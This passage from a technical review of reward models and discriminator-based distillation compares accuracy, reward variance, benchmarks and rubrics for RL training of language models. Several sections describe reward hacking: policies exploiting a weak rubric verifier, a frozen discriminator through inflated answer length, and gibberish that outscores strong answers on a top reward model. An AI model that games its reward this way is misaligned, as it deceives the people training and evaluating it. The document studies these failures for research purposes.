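A larger reward model doesn't reliably produce a better policy either. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the largest reward model it tested, with 72 billion parameters, led to the best style-controlled Arena-Hard score. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the 7-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. The choice of reward model changed programming test results by less than 1%.

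*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares reward models from several developers on one Llama policy, including five conventional ones with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All five raised the AlpacaEval score from 23.7 to at least 41, though the largest model produced the smallest gain. On Arena-Hard, however, only the 7-billion-parameter model improved on the starting score of 42.3, and the other four lowered it to between 37 and 40. Differences in training data probably explain some of this variation, since the models weren't all trained the same way.

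### Accuracy and reward variance

Testing every reward model in a full training run is expensive, so developers usually choose one by its accuracy on held-out pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed why this can lead to a poor choice even if the accuracy figure is perfectly reliable.

For a prompt $x$, accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model $r$ puts in the same order as the true reward $r_G$:

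$$\text{acc}_x(r) = P\big[\text{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big].$$

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for answers that the policy is likely to write:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them and on the policy. The policy matters because answers it never generates don't affect the variance.

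Suppose the policy is equally likely to write leaf answers A and B. One reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank A first, so their accuracy is the same. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number (a logit), and the policy-gradient step for A is

$$\pi(A)\big(r(A) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. This is $0.5 \times (1.0 - 0.95) = 0.025$ with the first reward model and $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$ with the second. After one step of size 1, the chance of writing A is 51.2% in the first case and 62.2% in the second. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.25.

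With a KL penalty, the difference persists even in the best policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes A 73% of the time under the first reward model and almost always under the second. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A team that swaps reward models without putting their scores on a common scale therefore also changes the strength of the penalty.

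Razin and colleagues proved three results about this. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward by $\gamma$, and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. The first result is a lower limit on that time:

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the answer length and the network. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

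The second result is that, for any starting policy, some reward model with $\text{acc}_x(r) = 1$ makes $t_\gamma$, now measured on the true reward, arbitrarily long. Another reward model, with $\text{acc}_x(r') \leq 2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, keeps $t_\gamma$ to at most a constant divided by $\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$. Here $y^*$ is an answer whose true reward exceeds the starting average by more than $\gamma$. With 100 possible answers, this second reward model can be wrong about 98% of pairs. It works by scoring $y^*$ far above every other answer, and its mistakes about the rest hardly matter.

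Finally, there are reward models $r$ and $r'$ and sets of starting policies $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$ such that $t_\gamma$ is bounded with $r$ but arbitrarily long with $r'$ for policies in $\Pi$, and the reverse for policies in $\Pi'$. In the proof, each reward model gives a high score to just one good answer. A policy that almost never writes that answer gets nearly the same score every time and learns very slowly.

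The last two results assume a policy with a separate logit for every answer, and all three assume exact gradients. They prove that accuracy can fail as a guide, but they don't show how often it does.

### Experiments with reward models of known accuracy

To find out, Razin and colleagues used one reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human preferences. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many of the labeled answers came from the policy itself (a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model) and how many came from other models. A sixth kept ArmoRM's rankings but scaled down its scores by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth reward and ArmoRM itself, after all the rewards were put on a common scale.

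| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

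The policy was trained with RLOO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards even raised the true reward more than training directly on ArmoRM, the trusted score, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

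After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to illustrate the point, so the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.98. It is also the highest correlation with variance that the paper reports. In three variations with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the figure was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. In all four settings, an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the shrunken reward, which was perfectly accurate by design.

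In the last two columns of the table, the trained reward model that did best on other models' answers did worst on the policy's own. Held-out pairs usually come from other models, so choosing a reward model by its performance on them can lead to the wrong choice, even leaving variance aside.

Of the four public reward models tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but was the least accurate. For a Llama 3.2 1B policy after SFT, training with RM-Gemma-2B raised that model's own score by 0.90, the most of the four, but the true reward by only 0.27, the least. The true reward rose for every policy, but RM-Gemma-2B never produced the largest gain.

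### What changes with GRPO

GRPO changes this argument because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. In the leaf example, the scores 1.0 and 0.9 become advantages of 1 and −1. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same advantages, even though the gap between them is ten times larger. With two answers per group, only their order matters. In larger groups, the relative distances between scores also matter, but their overall scale doesn't.

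The shrunken reward would also lose its disadvantage under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1,000. Low variance can still cause problems through tied scores and magnified noise. But the objection to judging a reward model by accuracy alone is much weaker under GRPO, as long as accuracy is measured on the policy's own answers.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on public reward models with GRPO, using two answers per prompt. The table lists the gain in true reward first with RLOO, then with GRPO. The reward models with the lowest and highest variance were the same for all three policies.

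| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (lowest variance) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B (highest variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.176, 0.131 | 0.148, 0.067 | 0.173, 0.101 | 0.108, 0.080 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.280, 0.290 | 0.278, 0.281 | 0.320, 0.274 | 0.274, 0.279 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105, 0.150 | 0.124, 0.159 | 0.097, 0.139 | 0.101, 0.140 |

With GRPO, the reward model with the lowest variance had the highest average for two policies and the second highest for the third. RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost the clear lead it had on the second policy with RLOO. Both results fit the argument about normalisation, but several of the gaps are within the variation between three runs, and the paper doesn't specify how its version of GRPO normalised the rewards. RM-Gemma-2B's own score still rose the most for every policy. That doesn't show that variance speeds up learning under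 GRPO, because the same change in the policy moves a more spread-out score further. A GRPO run with the shrunken reward would be a better test, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Reward errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) then asked, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which ranking errors do damage. Suppose the policy gives the best answer to a prompt, with a true reward of 1, 1% of the time and a mediocre answer, with a reward of 0.8, 20% of the time. All other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the first policy-gradient step pushes the mediocre answer up about 18 times as strongly as the best one. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. A reward model that wrongly scored that answer −1 would prevent this.

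Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's current average. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. These results are stronger evidence against relying on accuracy than the six-model experiment, because the 13 models were ordinary ones with a wide range of benchmark scores. The true reward was again ArmoRM, though similar trends appeared with a different true reward and with a GPT judge.

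### Benchmark scores as predictors

Benchmarks predict how well a reward model picks from a fixed set of answers. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. This fits the theory, since picking the top answer depends only on how the model ranks the answers.

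The benchmark was much less informative for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with PPO. The policy scored 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and DPO on the same preference data raised that to 60.3. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as DPO's. Each result is from the best checkpoint across several settings, which may have hidden declines late in training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they had started from a different model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from the policy's own model family, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

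High scores on the original RewardBench are even less informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently carry over to seven newer benchmarks. The checklist scores did worse than Skywork's reward model on RewardBench's hard chat questions (80.7 versus 89.9), but they gave the most consistent gains in training.

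Some newer measures look more promising. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone predicted the trained policies' quality poorly, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with that quality on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports higher correlations than other benchmarks, both for picking answers and for PPO. In both cases, the researchers tested their own measure, so independent replication with other policies would help.

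Until then, a small test on the team's own policy is a better guide than a leaderboard. The team can sample eight answers to each of 200 prompts, rank them using human judgments or a trusted score, and measure each reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on those answers. This should be enough to reject bad candidates, but the team still needs to do a short training run with each remaining one.

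The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on how its training pairs were made. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied pairs in which the chosen answer is the best of $N$. In the simplest case, where the rejected answer is a separate random draw, the learned ranking is correct for every $N$, but the gap between two scores grows in proportion to $N-1$. Going from best of two to best of eight makes the gaps seven times as large. Two reward models that learned the same ranking can therefore behave differently with PPO or RLOO.

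### When the reward rises and quality falls

The longer a policy trains on an imperfect reward, the more opportunity it has to exploit the reward's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in their 2022 work on scaling laws for reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the pattern as follows. The true reward at first grows like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Beyond some point, the true reward falls even though the reward model's score keeps rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for DPO at high divergence.

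Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with a list of weighted criteria. They changed only the model that decided which criteria an answer met, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models that had no part in training then checked those decisions.

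With the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the reward according to the three checkers levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier since the previous checkpoint that all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker verifier but stayed at 15–21% with the stronger one. Some of that rise could mean that real improvements had become rarer, leaving random errors as a larger share of new credits, but that wouldn't explain the widening gap between the two rewards. In many of the errors, the verifier gave full credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion.

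On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended. The stronger verifier's measured advantage therefore depends on when training stops. A substitution test should track the trusted score throughout both runs, use separate prompts to choose the stopping points, and compare the runs at their best points as well as their last. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so the peak and decline may occur at different steps in another run.

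A reward model with high benchmark scores can still make extreme errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that meaningless text could outscore GPT-5's answers on the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2. The KL penalty discourages such text in ordinary training, but someone should still read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

### Rubrics and checklists as replacements

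Rubrics and checklists replace a reward model's single learned score with explicit criteria. With the same critic, using checklist scores instead of overall scores produced a policy that scored 5.0 points higher on FollowBench. The difference was 3.5 points without the programs that checked some of the checklist items.

Explicit criteria can still leave out something important. In early runs, the checklist policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly. Mahmoud and colleagues found a larger problem with their stronger verifier. When three frontier models judged the medical answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had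 risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The judges had to rate conciseness separately, which may have made them harsher on long answers, but that wouldn't explain the drop in factual correctness. The rubrics are a plausible cause, since about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. HealthBench has a similar though smaller imbalance, so the stronger verifier's steady improvement there doesn't show whether the answers got better overall.

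Partial credit can also lead a policy to learn only the easier of two constraints. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, rewarding each separately could have this effect, whereas rewarding only fully correct answers could teach both. In other cases, partial credit worked as well or better. A team that replaces a reward model with a rubric should therefore also test different ways of combining the criteria into a score, since a poor result may come from the formula rather than the criteria.

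## Testing what a discriminator adds

Reward models and rubrics depend on a person or a model to judge answers, whereas a discriminator needs only teacher answers, which it learns to tell apart from the policy's own. SFT uses the same teacher text, so a discriminator is worth adding only if it does better than more SFT on that text or DPO on pairs made from it.

### How generative adversarial distillation works

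Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) for teachers such as GPT-5-Chat, whose developers provide text but not token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The teacher answers each training prompt once. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of chatbot conversations.
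2. In a warm-up epoch, the policy trains on those answers with SFT. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with a new final layer, much like a reward model. It trains alongside the policy to score the teacher's answers higher than the policy's.
3. After the warm-up, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The discriminator trains on eight new pairs, each with the teacher's answer as the better one and one of the policy's answers as the worse one. Steps 3 and 4 alternate for two epochs.

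The discriminator's loss is the same Bradley-Terry loss that trains ordinary reward models:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_T\sim\pi_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's score and $\pi_T$ the teacher. There are two differences from a reward model. The label depends only on who wrote the answer, and the discriminator keeps training as the policy changes.

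### The ideal reward

What would a perfect discriminator reward? Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give a proof that starts from two possible answers to the same prompt, A and B. A pair has A from the teacher and B from the policy with probability $\pi_T(A)\,\pi_\theta(B)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_T(B)\,\pi_\theta(A)$. The loss is lowest when the discriminator's predicted odds match the actual odds:

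$$D(A)-D(B) = \log\frac{\pi_T(A)\,\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_T(B)\,\pi_\theta(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_T(A)}{\pi_\theta(A)}-\log\frac{\pi_T(B)}{\pi_\theta(B)}.$$

One score function satisfies this condition for every pair of answers at once:

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The remaining reward depends on how much likelier the teacher is than the policy to write the answer, with no separate term for quality. A bold opening therefore earns as much reward as a correct explanation if the teacher is four times as likely as the policy to produce each.

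Up to a constant, the policy's average ideal reward is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$. On-policy distillation minimises the same divergence using the teacher's token probabilities, so GAD can be seen as an attempt to do on-policy distillation from text alone, although GRPO's rescaling changes the step sizes.

Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current policy writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. The ideal gap between their rewards is

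$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\log 16\approx 2.77.$$

Now suppose that recent versions of the policy wrote A and B equally often, and that half of the policy answers shown to the discriminator come from a pool of those older answers. The mixture contains 35% A and 65% B, so the gap shrinks to

$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65}=\log 7.43\approx 2.01.$$

A still earns more than B, but the reward depends less on the latest version of the policy. Because GRPO removes the overall scale of the scores, the pool affects training only when there are more than two kinds of answer and it changes the relative distances between their scores.

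A real discriminator may be far from this ideal. It gets one teacher answer per prompt, and long answers almost never repeat, so it can reach a low loss by giving all the policy's answers similar low scores. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, proved that, for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average score for the policy's answers, the loss is lowest when the policy's answers all score the same. GRPO, however, learns only from score differences within a group of answers to the same prompt. In a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the spread of scores in about 8.5% of groups was less than 15% of the overall spread, and this share hardly changed during training. In such groups, GRPO magnifies small differences that may be mostly noise.

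### Removing the discriminator

Ye and colleagues compared GAD with three epochs of SFT on the same teacher answers. For each test prompt, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer, then rated both that answer and the policy's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the policy's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts and the average over three other prompt sets.

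| Training | LMSYS-Chat | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD, no warm-up for the policy | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD, no warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

If the reference answer is rated 8, GAD's lead of 1.6 points corresponds to a rise from about 7.7 to 8.3. Both methods made three passes over the prompts, so extra passes can't explain the lead. However, GAD also used a lot of compute to write and score new answers.

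The last row is the closest thing here to a placebo test. The policy had its usual warm-up and the same reinforcement learning, but with a poorly prepared discriminator it did no better than SFT. So reinforcement learning on fresh answers wasn't enough by itself to beat SFT. However, a bad discriminator can make the policy worse, so a run with shuffled scores would be a cleaner test.

Answer length is a serious confounder. On LMSYS-Chat, the GAD policy's answers averaged 414 tokens, compared with 320 after SFT, 345 before training and 329 for the teacher. GAD's answers were longer than the SFT model's for all five policies on all four test sets. An ideal discriminator would discourage answers much longer than the teacher's, which this one evidently didn't do enough. Long answers aren't necessary for a high score, since the teacher scored 49.8 on the Dolly test set while averaging 149 tokens.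 But a weaker model may still gain from writing more, and the scores aren't corrected for length. In almost every match-up, human annotators also preferred GAD in more than half of comparisons and rejected it in under 30%, but people favour longer answers too, so length could still explain some of that preference.

The choice of checkpoint is another source of doubt. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers weren't too long. If 32 checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score would be about 0.6 points above the average by chance. They chose the SFT checkpoints the same way, but this advantage cancels out only if both methods' scores fluctuate equally.

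Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B as judge and one epoch of GAD instead of two after the warm-up. On LMSYS-Chat, GAD beat SFT by 1.4 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, 0.6 for a 1.5-billion Qwen and 0.5 for a 3-billion Llama, but trailed it by 0.5 for a 1-billion Llama. As in the original result, GAD mostly outperformed SFT, but the gain can be very small.

### Problems with known answers

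A discriminator seems to add much less when answers have to be correct. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics with GPT-5.2 as teacher, varying only the source of the reward. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 over 16 attempts per problem, with the model's thinking mode off and on.

| Reward | Thinking off | Thinking on |
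|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.2 | 70.4 |
| Discriminator | 27.5 | 70.7 |
| Teacher's overall score for each answer | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Rubric written and applied by the teacher | 65.0 | 75.4 |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could separate the weak policy's answers from the teacher's so easily that its scores barely differed among the policy's own answers. This fits the analysis by Cui and colleagues, although neither group measured this effect on these runs. The discriminator may also have detected style more easily than a mistake in a long calculation.

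The comparison isn't entirely even, because the other two rewards use a model that is strong at mathematics to check every new answer, while GAD uses only answers the teacher has already written. A team that can afford the calls (Hong and colleagues put the cost of a full rubric run at about \$1,500) should probably use one of those rewards for mathematics. For a team with only stored answers, the relevant comparison is with SFT. In a separate experiment with a different teacher, SFT raised the same starting score by 2.5 points, so the discriminator's 3.4-point gain may not be an improvement on SFT.

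### Freezing the discriminator

To test whether the discriminator has to keep training, Ye and colleagues trained a policy with SFT for one epoch, trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, the policy remained stable for thousands of steps.

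The ideal reward shows why freezing is risky even if the discriminator is perfect. Suppose it learned the exact ratio between the teacher and the reference model. The best policy under a KL penalty is then

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is exactly the teacher, which writes A 80% of the time in the two-answer example. With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy would write A 98.5% of the time, well above the teacher's rate. A discriminator refitted to that policy would score B 2.77 higher than A and push the policy back toward the teacher, but a frozen one would keep rewarding A.

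Ye and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ for GRPO, which does little to prevent overshooting. (GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the formula isn't exact for their runs.) A stronger penalty might have kept the frozen version stable for longer, and a fair comparison would tune $\beta$ separately for each version. The experiment also shows how long a frozen discriminator remained usable, which differs from how good the policy was at its best.

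### Replacing the discriminator with fixed pairs

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the discriminator. The original model answers every training prompt once, and each answer becomes the rejected response in a pair with the teacher's answer. The policy trains on the teacher's answers with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

DPO on these pairs has nearly the same target as a discriminator. In the ideal case, DPO's implicit reward is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the original model's, plus a constant for each prompt. GAD learns such a ratio in a separate network and keeps updating it, while SODA learns it once, within the policy. If SODA performs as well as GAD, most of GAD's benefit comes from contrasting the teacher's answers with the policy's, and the separate network isn't needed.

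The reported results support this. Across four policies and four test sets, SODA beat GAD 14 times, tied once and lost once, with an average lead of 0.9 points. SODA trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD, and used 27% less memory per GPU. For that policy, the LMSYS-Chat scores were 51.5 for SODA, 50.8 for GAD and 49.2 for SFT.

However, Chen and colleagues copied the GAD and SFT scores from the original GAD paper instead of rerunning the methods. SODA had three epochs of SFT before its preference stage, while GAD had one. SODA's test answers always used the most likely next token, whereas GAD's were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which sometimes picks less likely tokens. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge SODA's answers in both orders and averaged the ratings. Any of these differences could plausibly shift scores by a few tenths of a point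 or more, so the results don't show that SODA is better, but they do make it doubtful that GAD's discriminator is worth ten times the training time.

SODA's negatives are also as out of date as a frozen discriminator's, but this didn't seem to hurt it. Replacing the rejected answers with newer ones partway through training lowered the LMSYS-Chat score by 0.7 to 1.7 points. One likely reason is that later answers are closer to the teacher's in quality, which makes the labels less reliable. Unlike training against a frozen discriminator, DPO uses only existing answers, so the policy isn't writing new ones that might exploit an outdated reward.

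### Changing what the discriminator trains on

Ma and colleagues added the idea from the two-answer example to GAD. They drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, which covered about 16 training steps. The policy still learned only from its new answers. The pooled comparisons replaced new ones, so the amount of discriminator training stayed the same. For each of three seeds, both versions started from the same warm-up checkpoint. The table gives average scores on four test sets.

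| Policy | Judge | SFT | GAD | GAD with older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Mixing in older answers gained 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD. This is the best-controlled of these comparisons, because the two versions differ in only one setting and none of the judges comes from the teacher's model family. The gain was positive in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and test set, but these combinations share prompts and trained models, so they aren't independent.

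The table also provides another check on GAD's lead over SFT on Qwen, which is 0.1, 0.5 or 1.9 points, depending on the judge. In the original study, with GPT-4o as the only judge, the lead was about 1.7 points. A single judge therefore can't establish the size of an effect this small. For Qwen, changing the discriminator's training data mattered at least as much as adding a discriminator to SFT.

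It's less certain why the older answers helped. In one run that included them, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fluctuated less and fell below chance once instead of six times. Ma and colleagues also proved that including older answers improves the reward if this reduces random error by more than it adds bias, but they didn't test whether it did. None of the scores is corrected for length, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

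Other changes to the discriminator had effects of similar size. Cui and colleagues added a term to its loss that spreads out the scores within each group, then widened the larger gaps before computing the advantages. With GPT-5 as teacher, these changes gained 1.3 to 2.6 points over GAD on LMSYS-Chat. In the original study, GAD led SFT by 1.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. That lead fell to 0.4 when a standard classification loss replaced the Bradley-Terry loss, and to 0.3 when the discriminator had 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The two losses have the same ideal reward apart from a constant, so the theory doesn't explain why one worked better. GAD may therefore do badly because of poor settings, or may do well because it was tuned more carefully than the SFT baseline.

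### A discriminator with eight named features

It's hard to tell what a discriminator has learned when it reads whole answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts its discriminator to eight features of an answer. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five are the shares of different topics in the text, and the last is length. The method, PARED, fits a logistic regression to these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the teacher wrote the answer.

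GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 training answers, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained policies' answers with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, judging each pair in both orders. The win rates below exclude pairs where its two verdicts disagreed.

| Starting point | Features | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
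|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| After SFT | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| After SFT | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |

SFT alone reached 79.0%, so training on the frozen discriminator with length made the SFT model much worse. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the teacher's answers averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator rated the policy's answers as more teacher-like than the teacher's own about 92% of the time. With refitting, the average length reached 648 tokens, and the policy won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the policy trained on the frozen discriminator.

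Freezing the discriminator made almost no difference when length was not among its features. Refitting is therefore most useful when the discriminator can detect something that the policy can easily exaggerate. GAD's discriminator reads the full text, so it has many such features and probably needs refitting. For a discriminator with a few chosen features, leaving out the easily exploited ones may make refitting unnecessary. The runs with and without length came from separate evaluation batches, so the table doesn't reliably show which set of features is better.

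Wiliński and colleagues also tested PARED's discriminator without training the policy. It scored a randomly chosen GPT-5.1 answer above a randomly chosen gpt-oss-20b answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 gpt-oss-20b answers, its choice beat a random answer from the same set in only 58.2% of comparisons. The 16 answers were fairly similar, which limited the possible gain, but the result also illustrates that a discriminator can recognise the teacher's answers well without being much good at ranking the policy's.

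### Baselines without a discriminator

PARED's reward includes ratings from a much larger model, so its gains could come from those ratings instead of the discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues therefore trained policies directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. They also ran DPO with the teacher's answers as the chosen responses and saved Qwen answers as the rejected ones. The table gives win rates against each policy's original model, with length included and the discriminator refitted.

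| Training | Qwen, from original | Qwen, after SFT | Gemma, from original | Gemma, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

The discriminator clearly beat the direct reward in only one of the four settings, Qwen after SFT. The two tied on the original Qwen model, and the discriminator lost by 14 to 17 points on Gemma. A simpler explanation for the Qwen win than imitation of the teacher is that the discriminators could learn to weight harmlessness more heavily, especially for children. The helpfulness rater was told to give refusals 1 or 2 out of 10, however appropriate, while the harmlessness rater gave clear refusals of harmful requests 9 or 10. Full compliance with a harmful request could earn a high helpfulness rating and an equally low harmlessness rating, so the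 average barely differs between refusing and complying. Testing a direct reward with different weights set by hand for each audience would show whether a discriminator is needed to correct this.

Even this flawed direct reward won on Gemma. SFT on the teacher's answers left Gemma at 50.1%, which suggests that Gemma had little to gain from imitating them. A discriminator that rewards resemblance to the teacher would have the same limitation, while a direct reward can push a policy past its teacher. PARED also made little progress at imitation when it started from the original Gemma model, since its discriminator could separate the policy's answers from the teacher's almost as well at the end of training as at the start. For Qwen after SFT, the win rate rose even though the policy's features moved slightly further from the teacher's, so closer imitation doesn't explain that gain.

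The DPO baseline closely resembles SODA. After SFT on Qwen, it came within 3.8 points of PARED without the larger model's ratings and with 250 training steps instead of 1,250. On Gemma, the rejected answers came from Qwen, which probably made DPO weaker there. These results suggest that fixed pairs can recover part of the gain with less compute, but they don't show how DPO would do with the same amount. Each figure comes from a single training run and one judge, whose verdicts may partly reflect style or length.

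### A decisive comparison

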